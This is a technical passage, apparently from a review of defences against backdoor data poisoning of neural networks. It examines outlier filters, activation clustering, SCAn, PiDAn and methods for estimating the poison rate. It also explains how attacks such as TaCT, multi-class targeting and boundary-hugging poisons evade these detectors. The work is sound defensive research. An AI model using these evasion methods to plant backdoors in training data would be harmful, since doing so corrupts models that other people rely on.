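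These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors can be much less sensitive to the assumed rate. Anderson and Phillips corrupted 20% of the data in Gaussian samples and varied the assumed rate from 1% to 46%. In the four combinations of covariance and corruption they tried, most estimators gave nearly the same error at every assumed rate.

The exceptions depended on how each estimator uses the rate. Projected gradient descent and the QUE estimator with its stopping rule got worse when the assumed rate was too low, but not when it was too high. At β = 0.05, for example, the rule stops the QUE estimator once it has deleted about 10% of the data, even though 20% is corrupt.

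By contrast, the two estimators that delete a fixed share of the data, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and the simplified Lee–Valiant estimator, got worse as the assumed rate rose in two of the four settings and ended up less accurate than the plain average. In one of those settings, the adversary removed clean points and added none, so trimming could only delete good data. Both estimators also got worse at high assumed rates in a separate test on uncorrupted data, which is what a defender has when the dataset contains no poison.

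This is encouraging for estimators that check their own progress, but it doesn't show that a filter can tolerate the same errors in the assumed rate. The experiment measures the error of a mean, and deleting half of the clean points at random raises the typical error by only about 41%. The Gaussian data also have no rare subgroups to lose. A network retrained on half of its data could perform worse in ways that this experiment would not detect.

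The closest thing to a sensitivity test for SPECTRE is an experiment in which Hayase and colleagues varied the number of examples removed from zero to twice the true number of poisons. Results changed little once the number removed exceeded the true number of poisons. SPECTRE normally removes 1.5 times the assumed number, so the tested range corresponds to assumed rates from zero to about a third above the true rate. The defender who assumes 500 poisons when there are 125 would remove 750 examples, which is six times the true number and far outside that range.

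The robust estimator also used the correct ε throughout, so a wrong value never affected the ranking. The results cover only the share of poison removed, not accuracy or attack success after retraining.

When Hayase and colleagues replaced the robust covariance with the ordinary one, the number of poisons removed fell from 124 to 51 in a test with 125 poisons and a one-pixel trigger. The remaining 74 were enough for the attack to have some success. This gives some idea of the damage a wrong β could do, though it might be much less than the damage from removing the robust step entirely. These experiments don't show how much.

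### A correct rate and a bad ranking

A filter can fail even when the defender knows the exact poison rate. Hayase and colleagues gave the spectral-signature filter the correct count of 125 one-pixel poisons. It deleted 188 images, none of them poisoned, and the attack success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4%. Deleting 188 images at random would have removed four or five poisons.

Hayase and colleagues attribute the increase to the loss of clean images, but that is doubtful because the deletions raised the poison-to-clean ratio only from 2.5% to 2.6%, and each figure comes from a single training run. In other tests where the filter removed none of the poisons, the attack success rate sometimes fell sharply, for example from 90.8% to 36.7% with 250 poisons and a three-pixel trigger. Differences this large probably reflect chance variation between training runs. The filter clearly failed to help,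 but the evidence that it made the attack stronger is weak.

SPECTRE was far more reliable with the correct rate, but it still failed in some cases. Against a three-pixel attack that labelled dogs as cats, it removed one of 125 poisoned images, and the attack success rate after retraining was 66.8%. When the attacker labelled deer as cars, SPECTRE removed none. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined.

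Deleting more images than there are poisons does not make up for a poor ranking either. *SAGE* (2026) compared several filters on CIFAR-10 against attacks that use 500 poisons and no trigger. Meta-Sift deleted 1,000 images in every setting, twice the number of poisons, yet caught at most 105 poisons on average. EPIC deleted more than 9,000 images in one group of tests. The paper's own filter, which starts from examples that the defender has verified, ranked the images better, so it caught more than 480 poisons while deleting between 769 and 995 images.

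*TraceGuard* had the same trouble with the BadCLIP++ attack. At each of four poison rates below 5%, it deleted 10% of the data but caught no poison. When the rate was 20%, it deleted almost exactly 20% of the data, caught all the poison and cut the attack success rate from 99.2% to 4.0%. At the lower rates, the defender lost clean data, as with an overestimate, and kept the backdoor, as with an underestimate.

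In the deer example, suppose the ranking is no better than chance, so the 125 poisons are spread evenly through the 5,125 images. A defender who assumed 500 poisons would remove about 18 of the 125, along with more than 730 real deer. The one-pixel attack mostly fails with 31 poisons, but to get down to that number the defender would have to delete about three quarters of the class.

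## Deciding whether a class is poisoned at all

In the deer example, only one of the ten classes contains poison. Filtering only that class would spare most of the clean images that the defender loses by filtering every class. If the dataset contained no poison, the best choice would be to delete nothing. The outlier scores only rank the examples within a class, so the defender needs a separate test for whether a class contains poison.

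Most such tests assume that the representations of a clean class form one group and those of a poisoned class form two. But an algorithm set to find two groups will also find them in clean data.

### Splitting every class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple version of the idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes the activations of its last hidden layer and handles each class separately. Independent component analysis reduces each example's activations to ten numbers. Then k-means divides the class into two clusters by placing two centres and assigning each example to the nearer one.

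When a class contained poison, k-means put the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the clean ones more than 99% of the time. But k-means also splits a clean class in two, so Chen and colleagues proposed three tests to decide whether either cluster is poison. They tried the tests on ten classes of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, using a poisoned and a clean version of each class.

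| Follow-up test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes | Suggested cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 | 1 |
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% | The highest poison rate the defender expects |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 | Between 0.10 and 0.15 |

To compute the reclassification score, the defender removes a cluster, trains a new network without it, and uses that network to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number that receive their original label, and p the number that receive the most common other label. The cluster counts as poison if l/p is below 1. Suppose the removed cluster holds 125 altered images of trucks labelled "deer". The new network should classify most of them as trucks, so l is small and p is large. If the cluster held real deer instead, the network should classify most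 of them as deer, so l would be larger than p.

This test separated poisoned from clean classes by a wide margin, and Chen and colleagues recommend it over the others. Its main drawback is the extra training. It also relies on the poison being mislabelled, which is the only kind Chen and colleagues tested. In a label-consistent attack, the removed images really are deer, and if the new network recognises enough of them, l/p will exceed 1 and the test will treat the cluster as clean.

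Comparing cluster sizes needs no retraining. If 15% of a class is poison, the clusters should hold about 15% and 85% of the examples, whereas k-means tends to cut a clean class near the middle. The clean classes split between roughly 50/50 and 70/30. The defender flags a cluster if its share of the class is below the highest poison rate an attacker could plausibly reach, so the test requires an upper bound on the unknown poison rate. The bound also has to be quite exact, because the most heavily poisoned class split 29/71 and two clean classes split 30/70. A bound of 33% would flag both clean classes, and a bound of 25% would miss the poisoned one.

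The silhouette score measures how well a split into two clusters fits the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The example's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the class's score is the average over its examples. A score near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means the split divides a single group of points.

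The scores of clean and poisoned classes overlap. A defender who flagged every score above 0.10 would have flagged three of the ten clean classes and missed two of the ten poisoned ones. Raising the cutoff to 0.15 would have cleared all the clean classes but missed four poisoned ones. A class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. Chen and colleagues suggest using trusted clean data to set the cutoff if the defender has some.

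Poison made up 10% to 33% of the target class in all these experiments. However, the 10% figure for film reviews appears to be the ratio of poisoned to clean reviews, since the clusters held 479 and 4,798 reviews. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not create a working backdoor with 10% poison or less. The pixel attack on CIFAR-10 succeeds more than half the time when only 2.4% of the deer class is poison, so these results provide little evidence about the rates that matter for that attack.

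### One Gaussian or two

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack that defeats activation clustering and a test that can still detect the attack. An ordinary trigger works on images of any class, so the network learns to represent it separately from the rest of the image, and the poisoned images form their own cluster. In the new attack, TaCT, the trigger works only on images from a source class the attacker chooses. The attacker adds the usual mislabelled images and "cover" images from other classes, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. To fit both kinds, the network has to combine the trigger with the ordinary features of the source class, so the poisoned representations mix with the clean ones.

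The attack needs few cover images. When cover images made up 0.1% of a traffic-sign dataset and the mislabelled images made up 2%, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes.

The test, SCAn (statistical contamination analyser), uses the other classes to estimate how much a clean class should vary. It treats each representation r as the sum of a class centre μ and a variation e. In face recognition, the centre would describe whose face it is, and the variation would cover lighting, pose and expression. SCAn assumes that e follows the same Gaussian distribution in every class, with covariance S, which it estimates from a small clean reference set that the defender trusts.

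For each class, SCAn then tests whether all the examples share one centre μ or fall into two groups with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance S. To find the groups, it assigns the examples at random, estimates the two centres, reassigns each example to the group that fits it better, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

The statistic J is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihoods. The log-density of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared distance (r−μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r−μ), which measures distance in units of the normal spread. Since S is the same under both explanations, the constants cancel, leaving

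J = Σᵢ [(rᵢ−μ)ᵀS⁻¹(rᵢ−μ) − (rᵢ−μ_c(i))ᵀS⁻¹(rᵢ−μ_c(i))]

where c(i) is the group, 1 or 2, that contains example i. J is therefore the total reduction in squared distance when two centres replace one. If each centre is the average of its group, the sum simplifies to

J = (n₁n₂/n)D²

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n is their total, and D is the distance between their centres in the same units. For 5,000 clean deer and 500 poisons, a correct split gives 455D², and for 125 poisons it gives 122D². At the same distance, J is nearly proportional to the amount of poison.

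### Why the textbook cutoff fails

To turn J into a decision, the defender has to know how large it gets when a class is clean. A theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938 gives the distribution of J for many pairs of models. If the simpler model is true and there are enough data, J follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters in the larger model. Tang and colleagues start from this theorem, but its conditions do not hold for mixtures.

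The theorem requires the simpler model to correspond to a single setting of the larger model's parameters, away from the edge of the permitted range. A mixture of two Gaussians fails both conditions. It becomes one Gaussian when the second group's share is zero, which is at the edge of the range because a share can't be negative, and the second centre could then be anywhere without changing the model. It also becomes one Gaussian when the two centres coincide, and then the share could be anything. With so many settings that describe clean data, a fitting procedure can search the whole space for a chance clump, and J comes out larger than the theorem predicts.

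SCAn departs further from the theorem because it assigns each example wholly to one group after looking at the data. For example, splitting 5,000 clean values from a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 down the middle gives two halves with averages of about −0.80 and 0.80, so J is about 3,180. Under the chi-squared distribution, J would average 1 with one extra centre.

The mismatch also shows up in real data. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives each example in a class a weight, designed so that poisoned and clean examples receive different weights, and then tests whether the weights fit one Gaussian or two. In 13 networks with only two classes each, the test statistic for the clean class ranged from 26 to 119. The two-Gaussian model has three extra parameters, so the textbook cutoff is 16.3, which a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds only once in a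 thousand times. That cutoff would have flagged all 13 clean classes. The poisoned classes scored from 360 to 1,104, so a higher cutoff could have separated them from the clean classes in these networks.

### Comparing the classes with each other

SCAn gets round the problem by comparing each class with the rest of the dataset. It subtracts the median J of all the classes from each J and divides by a robust measure of spread:

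J* = |J − median(J)| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the classes' J values from their own median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the values are Gaussian. SCAn flags a class when J* exceeds e², or about 7.39. If the median J is 3,200 and the MAD is 100, SCAn flags any class whose J is above about 4,295 or, because of the absolute value, below about 2,105.

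In the published procedure, Tang and colleagues first subtract the degrees of freedom k from J and divide by √(2k), a step that follows from Wilks's theorem. They use the same k for every class, so this step cancels out of J*. The average and spread for a clean class therefore come from the data, and the theorem doesn't have to give the right value for either.

The comparison still depends on the clean classes being similar. J grows with the number of examples, so a clean class twice as large as another will have a J about twice as high. Subgroups within a clean class also raise J. On a dataset of faces, Tang and colleagues noticed that people with both baby and adult photographs had higher scores than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

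The cutoff's false positive rate also depends on the shape of the distribution. Tang and colleagues state that a clean class would exceed e² less than one time in a billion, but this holds only if the clean scores follow a Gaussian curve far into its tail, and the median and MAD don't show whether they do.

The method can't work with only two classes, because both lie equally far from their median, so J* is 0.67 for each, however much poison one of them contains. When Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on a dataset of dogs and fish, they compared the two raw values of J instead.

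### How well SCAn performed

For each type of attack, Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks on GTSRB, a dataset of images of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and 320 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of clean classes that each test flagged when its cutoff was low enough to catch 99% of the poisoned classes.

| Attack and dataset | SCAn | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger, GTSRB | 0% | 0% |
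| Ordinary trigger, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| TaCT, GTSRB | 0.15% | 90.6% |
| TaCT, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 47.8% |

These figures show that SCAn ranks classes well, but not how often a defender would raise a false alarm, because setting a cutoff that catches 99% of poisoned classes requires knowing which classes are poisoned.

The classes also contained a lot of poison. For TaCT on GTSRB, Tang and colleagues added 800 mislabelled images, by their description 2% of the dataset. An average class has only about 910 clean images, so poison made up about 47% of a typical target class. On CIFAR-10, the target class had 1,000 mislabelled images and 5,000 clean ones, so the rate was about 17%, seven times that in the deer example.

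SCAn needed little clean data. Most of the comparisons used 1,000 clean images, and in one experiment, clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough. SCAn still worked when up to about 17% of each class in the reference set was poisoned. PiDAn also needs clean images, and worked reliably once they equaled about 1% of the training set.

An attacker can make poisoned classes harder for SCAn to detect by targeting many classes at once. With clean images equal to 1% of GTSRB, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class. With 18%, it could handle 21 targets out of 43. Once more than half the classes are poisoned, more clean data does not help, because the median class is itself poisoned and high values of J look normal.

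When Tang and colleagues targeted more than half the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%. A defender might notice the lower accuracy, but only if they had some idea of how accurate a clean network would be. The reclassification test of Chen and colleagues judges each class separately, so it doesn't need most classes to be clean. In their main experiment on handwritten digits, all ten classes were targets.

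### SPECTRE's choice of a target class

SPECTRE also compares classes, but it filters only the class with the highest mean QUE score and uses no cutoff. Hayase and colleagues report that this picked the correct class for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

That is a strong result for a defender who already knows that exactly one class is poisoned. But the routine is flawed as a test for poison, because some class always has the highest score. Given a clean dataset, SPECTRE still selects a class and deletes 1.5βn examples from it. If two classes are poisoned, it leaves one of them untouched.

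A defender could set a cutoff on the score, but scores vary greatly between attacks. In Hayase and colleagues' plots, the mean score of the deer class peaks at around 100 or more for a label-consistent attack with 500 poisons, but stays below 2 for a pixel attack with 31 poisons. Any cutoff low enough to catch the weaker attack would leave little room for variation among clean classes.

The routine also takes the poison rate as an input, and a wrong value distorts the scores. The defender would therefore need a reasonable estimate of the rate before running the test meant to show whether it is zero.

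### Cutoffs on other data and networks

The silhouette score performed poorly in later experiments. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, ran activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with two networks that differed only in width. They chose the cutoff for each network to detect as many attacks as possible without flagging any clean dataset. The best cutoff was 0.52 for the wide network and 0.29 for the narrow one, both far above the 0.10 to 0.15 that Chen and colleagues had suggested. Even with its tuned cutoff, the test missed more than half of 18 attacks on the wide network, although poison made up about a tenth of the target class.

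Wang and colleagues used the original range of cutoffs on ImageNet and GTSRB, with three kinds of attack. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the attacks.

| Test and cutoff | ImageNet: poisoned classes found | ImageNet: clean classes flagged | GTSRB: poisoned classes found | GTSRB: clean classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, 0.10 | 50–51% | 38–40% | 77–100% | 60–62% |
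| Silhouette, 0.12 | 5–10% | 20–22% | 33–67% | 32–36% |
| Silhouette, 0.15 | 0–3% | 0–3% | 3% | 19–20% |
| SCAn | 83–100% | 4.2–6.8% | 97–100% | 4.8–5.9% |
| PiDAn, 3 | 88–100% | 1.6–2.1% | 97–100% | 4.0–5.5% |

At a cutoff of 0.15 on GTSRB, the silhouette score flagged clean classes about six times as often as poisoned ones. No other cutoff would have helped much, because scores for both clean and poisoned classes ranged from about 0.08 to 0.14.

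With less poison, the signal can disappear. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, Hammoud and Ghanem (2021) hid a trigger in the image frequencies to which a network is most sensitive. In two of their networks trained with 0.4% of the dataset poisoned, no class had a silhouette score that stood out. On CIFAR-10, that rate is 200 images, or about 4% of the target class, and the attack succeeded 91% of the time on one of these architectures and 95% on the other.

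SCAn performed much better than activation clustering, but its false alarms are a concern. Tang and colleagues found that SCAn could catch 99% of TaCT targets on GTSRB while wrongly flagging only 0.15% of clean classes, whereas Wang and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 4.8% under the same kind of attack. The gap could come from the cutoff or from other differences in the set-up, and each team was comparing its own method with a rival's. If Wang and colleagues used the published cutoff of e², false alarms were far more common than one in a billion.

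PiDAn's results suggest the same weakness in the tail. PiDAn also compares classes by their distance from the median, and Wang and colleagues use a Gaussian to match its cutoffs to confidence levels. A cutoff of 2 should flag 2.3% of clean classes but flagged 10% to 13%, and a cutoff of 3 should flag about 0.1% but flagged 1.6% to 5.5%. Comparing classes with each other gives a sensible centre and scale, but clean classes produce extreme values far more often than a Gaussian would.

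### False alarms over many classes

A defender has to run the test on every class, so even a small false-alarm rate adds up. If each clean class has a probability a of being flagged, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm among m clean classes is

1 − (1−a)ᵐ

The next table applies this formula to datasets that contain no poison.

| False alarms per clean class | At least one among 10 classes | At least one among 1,000 classes | Average number among 1,000 |
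|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (SCAn, lowest rate above zero in Tang and colleagues' tests) | 1.5% | 78% | 1.5 |
| 1.6% (PiDAn, lowest rate in Wang and colleagues' tests) | 15% | Over 99.9% | 16 |
| 4.2% (SCAn, lowest rate in Wang and colleagues' tests) | 35% | Over 99.9% | 42 |
| 6.8% (SCAn, highest rate in Wang and colleagues' tests) | 51% | Over 99.9% | 68 |

The probabilities are approximate because scores from the same network are not independent, especially when each one depends on a shared median. The averages in the last column do not require independence. The rates come from clean classes in poisoned datasets. A wholly clean dataset would probably give similar figures, because one poisoned class among 20 or 43 hardly moves the median, but this is an inference.

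To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the defender would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per class with ten classes, and about 0.005% with a thousand. Confirming the lower rate would take nearly 60,000 clean classes with no false alarms. Tang and colleagues' GTSRB experiments included 57,792 clean classes for each type of attack, but these were the same 43 traffic signs repeated across many networks, so they are little evidence of how often an unusual class in a new dataset would be flagged.

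Xiang and colleagues built the number of classes into their test, which works in a different way. For every ordered pair of classes, it searches for the smallest change that, when added to images of one class, makes the network assign at least 95% of them to the other. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so an unusually small change suggests a trigger. For each possible target class, the test fits a distribution to the results for all the other targets and computes a p-value, the probability of seeing so small a change by chance. It then takes the smallest p-value of the K classes, p_min, and converts it to

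p = 1 − (1−p_min)ᴷ

This is the false-alarm formula again, with p_min in place of a. A p-value of 0.01 would look suspicious for a single class, but if it is the smallest of ten classes, the formula raises it to 0.096, above the usual limit of 0.05.

The test needs neither a poison rate nor a clean reference set. On CIFAR-10, it detected all 18 attacks on both networks and identified the right target each time. Xiang and colleagues also ran it on 12 networks trained on clean data, and it raised one false alarm. This result fits the intended false-alarm rate of 5%, which would produce at least one false alarm in 12 runs nearly half the time, but it also fits a rate as high as 38%.

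The method looks for faint patterns or changes to a few pixels that the attacker adds in the same way to every image, so it might miss a large visible object or a trigger that varies from image to image. The number of searches also rises from 90 for ten classes to 999,000 for a thousand.

### What a defender can do with an uncertain test

A test with frequent false alarms can still be better than no test when there are few classes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with TaCT on ImageNet, SCAn flagged 96% of poisoned classes and 5.3% of clean ones. At those rates on CIFAR-10, a defender would filter about 0.5 clean classes on average, instead of all nine. If the filter removes 750 images per filtered class, the average number removed from clean classes falls from 6,750 to about 360.

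With a thousand classes and one target, the same rates produce about 53 false alarms, so only about one flagged class in 55 is poisoned. The defender can use the flags as a shortlist for a more laborious check. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the images in each cluster, or listing the most prominent words if the data are text. In their film-review data, the smaller cluster of a class labelled "negative" stood out because its main words included "good", "fun" and the attacker's trigger, a made-up signature. This kind of check is easy when the poisoned examples are mislabelled, but much harder for a label-consistent attack.

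A missed class is more serious than a false alarm, because all its poison stays in the training set. The 96% detection rate comes from classes where a third of the images were poison. When Wang and colleagues reduced the poison-to-clean ratio to 5%, PiDAn's score for the target class fell to about 2, below the cutoff of 3. The attack still succeeded 65% of the time on ImageNet and 80% on GTSRB. The 125 poisons in the deer class are a ratio of only 2.5%. A defender who took a negative result as proof that the poison rate is zero could therefore skip the filter and train a network with a working backdoor.

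## Estimating the rate from the data

A defender who suspects the deer class still has to estimate how much of it is poison. The defender sees only the mixture of clean and poisoned examples, so every estimate depends on an assumption about what the class would look like without the attack. Some methods assume only that the classes should be the same size, while others need a set of trusted examples. An attacker who knows the assumption can often push the estimate up or down.

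### Counting labels

Adding 125 altered truck images to the deer class of CIFAR-10 brings it to 5,125 images, while every other class has 5,000. A defender who knows that the classes should be equal in size can take the excess as the number of poisons. The estimated rate is then 125/5,125, or 2.4%, which is the true rate.

Few datasets are so regular. In a random sample of 50,000 images from a source with ten equally common classes, the largest class would typically have about 100 more than its share by chance. Natural imbalance is often much greater. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered this defence for a face-recognition dataset and rejected it because some people already had far more photographs than others. One of their attacks needed only five poisoned images among about 600,000, too few to detect by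 counting labels.

A naturally common class therefore looks poisoned. An attacker can also make a poisoned class look clean by overwriting deer images, which leaves the class size unchanged, or by adding harmless images to the other classes.

### A break in the sorted scores

If clean and poisoned examples have clearly different scores, the sorted scores should jump where one group ends and the other begins. The position of the jump then gives the number of poisons. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this idea against poison that is meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. Their method has five steps:

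1. Train a classifier on all the data, stopping early so that it does not memorise the labels.
2. Record the probability that the classifier gives to each example's own label.
3. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest.
4. Find where they rise most steeply, using a sliding window to smooth out noise, and delete the examples below that point.
5. Retrain on the rest, score the whole dataset again, and repeat until the cutoff settles.

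A perfect classifier would give mislabelled examples a probability of 0 and correctly labelled ones a probability of 1, so the jump between them would be obvious. The estimated rate is the share of examples below the cutoff. It is a dataset poison rate because the method sorts all the classes together.

Müller and colleagues tested the method on seven small datasets, each with 100 to 300 clean training examples. The table shows the range of estimates across the datasets. Each estimate is an average over five runs.

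| True rate | Lowest estimate | Mean estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 11.3% |

The estimates are close to the true rate at 5% and 10%. They never reach zero, because any sorted list has a steepest point, so an estimate of 2% is not evidence of poison.

A method can also estimate the rate reasonably well while choosing poorly which examples to delete. On a dataset of spam emails with 10% poison, the method estimated 7.2%. It missed more than half of the poison, equal to 5.5% of the dataset, but the clean emails it deleted, equal to 2.8%, partly offset this error in the estimate.

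Label probabilities are a bad score for backdoor attacks, because a network that has learned the trigger gives the altered trucks a high probability of being deer. A defender could look for a break in outlier scores instead. *TraceGuard* does something similar with five rankings of the data. It counts how many of the rankings place each example in their top 10%. For a candidate share p of the data, it computes the contrast c, which is the average count inside the candidate set minus the average count outside. Among the candidates with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the largest value of

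p(c − 2)

The factor p favours larger sets, and subtracting 2 stops the set from growing when the contrast is weak. If no candidate qualifies, the rule uses the smallest share in its list. A later step may replace the chosen set, but the filter always deletes some examples. On data with no poison, it deleted 5% to 10% of the examples when they all came from one source and 20% when they came from several.

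The result for mixed sources shows that a natural subgroup can also create a break. Müller and colleagues expect their method to do badly when class sizes are unequal too, presumably because a classifier gives low probability to the correct label when it has seen few examples of that class. An attacker could vary the strength of the trigger so that the scores change gradually from poisoned to clean examples. The attacker could instead include a few extreme poisons that create a steep break high in the ranking, and the estimate would miss the rest.

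### Variance and skewness

Poison increases the variance of a class, but the size of the increase alone does not determine the rate. In the mixture model of Tran and colleagues, the increase is ε(1−ε)Δ², where Δ is now the distance between the clean and poisoned means, so a few distant poisons can add as much variance as many nearby ones. The table compares two such cases, with distances in standard deviations of the clean data.

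| | ε = 0.02, Δ = 7 | ε = 0.10, Δ = 3.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Added variance, ε(1−ε)Δ² | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Third central moment, ε(1−ε)(1−2ε)Δ³ | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The top eigenvalue, which is the variance along the top direction, is therefore the same for both classes, even though one has five times the poison rate of the other.

The third central moment separates them. It is the average cube of each value's distance from the overall mean, and it measures how lopsided the data are. The poisoned group lies (1−ε)Δ above the overall mean, and the clean group lies εΔ below it. If each group is symmetric and both have the same spread, variation within the groups contributes nothing, which leaves

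ε(1−ε)³Δ³ − (1−ε)ε³Δ³ = ε(1−ε)(1−2ε)Δ³

A small, distant group makes the data more lopsided than a large, nearby one. If A is the added variance and B the third moment, the defender can eliminate Δ by computing R = B²/A³ and then solve for the rate:

ε = ½(1 − √(R/(R+4)))

In the first case R is 47 and the formula gives 2%. In the second R is 7.1 and it gives 10%.

The calculation is fragile because real clean data may not be symmetric. Suppose the clean images in the second case have a skewness of 1, half that of an exponential distribution. The estimate falls from 10% to about 6% if the long tail points towards the poison, and rises to about 17% if it points away. Hayase and colleagues found heavy tails in clean representations, so a defender cannot assume that clean data are well behaved. If the variances of the poisoned and clean groups, σ_W² and σ_D², differ, they cause a further error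 by adding 3ε(1−ε)Δ(σ_W² − σ_D²) to the third moment.

The formula performs worst when there is no poison, because A and B are then both close to zero and the estimate depends on their ratio. If the defender underestimates the variance of 5,000 clean, symmetric values by 5%, the formula will usually return a rate between 8% and 50%.

A clean subgroup that lies to one side has the same effect on the moments as poison, so the formula returns the subgroup's share. An attacker could use two triggers that move the representations in opposite directions by the same distance. The third moment would then be zero, and the estimate would be 50% no matter how little poison there was.

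### Mixture models

Variance and skewness summarise the data in two numbers. A mixture model describes the whole distribution as a sum of simple components, such as Gaussians, each with its own centre, spread and share of the data. If the poison forms its own components, their combined share is the poison rate.

The defender has to choose the number of components, since adding more always improves the fit. The Bayesian information criterion charges for each extra parameter. For a model with m parameters, n examples and log-likelihood L, the cost is

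½ m log n − L

and the defender picks the model with the lowest cost.

The penalty for an extra component can be too high for rare poison to get its own. Suppose each component is a Gaussian in 512 dimensions with a separate variance for each dimension. An extra component adds 1,025 parameters, which carry a log-likelihood penalty of about 4,400 in a class of 5,125 images. To offset that penalty, the component would have to raise the log-likelihood of each of the 125 poisons by about 35. If the gain came only from moving the centre, the poisons would have to lie about 8.4 standard deviations from the clean images. For 500 poisons, the distance falls to 4.2.

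Clean classes also need several components. In *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues fitted mixtures to five clean CIFAR-10 classes, and the criterion selected 11 to 15 components for each. The defender therefore needs a rule for deciding which components are suspect.

Li and colleagues look for examples that fit another class better than their own. For each component, their algorithm compares three options: keeping it unchanged, removing it and reassigning its examples, or moving out only the examples that fit another class better and refitting the component to the rest. It makes whichever change lowers the total cost most, and repeats until no change helps. The examples that end up in another class count as poison.

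They tested this mainly on mislabelled data. Multiplying their detection and false-alarm rates by the size of each dataset gives roughly how many examples the method flagged. Their image datasets have five classes each, and STL10 is a smaller collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples | Flagged examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 2,000 | 3,280 |
| Emails | 6,000 | 6,460 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 530 |
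| CIFAR-10 | 800 | 1,730 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 6,970 |
| STL10 | 0 | 0 |
| STL10 | 100 | 94 |
| STL10 | 500 | 410 |

The count is close to the true number on STL10 but more than double it in one of the CIFAR-10 tests. A defender with a new dataset would not know which result to expect.

Ambiguous clean examples are one cause of overestimates. Li and colleagues report that the method flagged 789 emails when there was no attack, and that these emails fitted the "spam" and "not spam" classes about equally well. Attackers can use the same ambiguity to hide poison. When they mislabelled only news articles near the boundary between topics, the method found 67.8% of the poison, down from 87.4%, which would also lower the estimated rate.

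The method is also poorly suited to some backdoors. If the altered trucks formed a tight cluster far from both real deer and real trucks, they would get their own component in the deer class. No other class would fit them better, so the algorithm would not move them. In a test with correctly labelled but subtly altered images, which is closer to a backdoor attack, the method cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 46%.

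### A distribution over possible rates

*Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2023) also uses a mixture model. It estimates a probability distribution over the contamination factor, its term for the share of anomalies in a dataset, rather than committing to one set of suspect components.

They first run ten anomaly detectors, each with a different definition of an unusual example, and describe every example by its ten scores. They fit a Gaussian mixture to these scores, with a prior that lets the data determine the number of components. They then rank the components from most to least anomalous. A component ranks high if its scores are high on average and vary little.

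The method assumes that a component can be anomalous only if every component above it is too. For each number k, it computes the probability that exactly the top k components are anomalous, then uses these probabilities to average the possible totals of anomalous data. For example, the top component might hold 1% of the data and the second 2%. If the method assigns equal probability to only the top one being anomalous and to both being anomalous, the distribution of the total has peaks near 1% and 3%, with a mean of 2%.

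To turn rankings into probabilities, the method requires the user to estimate the probability that the data contain no anomalies and the probability that more than 15% are anomalies. Perini and colleagues set both to 1%. The method then adjusts its settings so that the final distribution matches these estimates.

On 22 datasets, including two on ice forming on wind turbines, the mean of the distribution was off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 points for the best of 21 alternative rules. The distribution was also well calibrated. The share of datasets whose true value fell in a given interval was always within ten percentage points of the probability the method gave that interval.

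Changing either answer to anything from 0.01% to 10% made little difference to the average error. Perini and colleagues report the resulting errors as 0.252 to 0.32 but describe them as similar to the original 0.026, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The number of detectors mattered more, and calibration was worse when they used only three.

These are good results for anomaly detection, but an error of 2.6 points is larger than the poison rate in the deer example. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) cites a median anomaly share of 5% across 57 benchmark datasets, and still describes estimating the share as a challenge.

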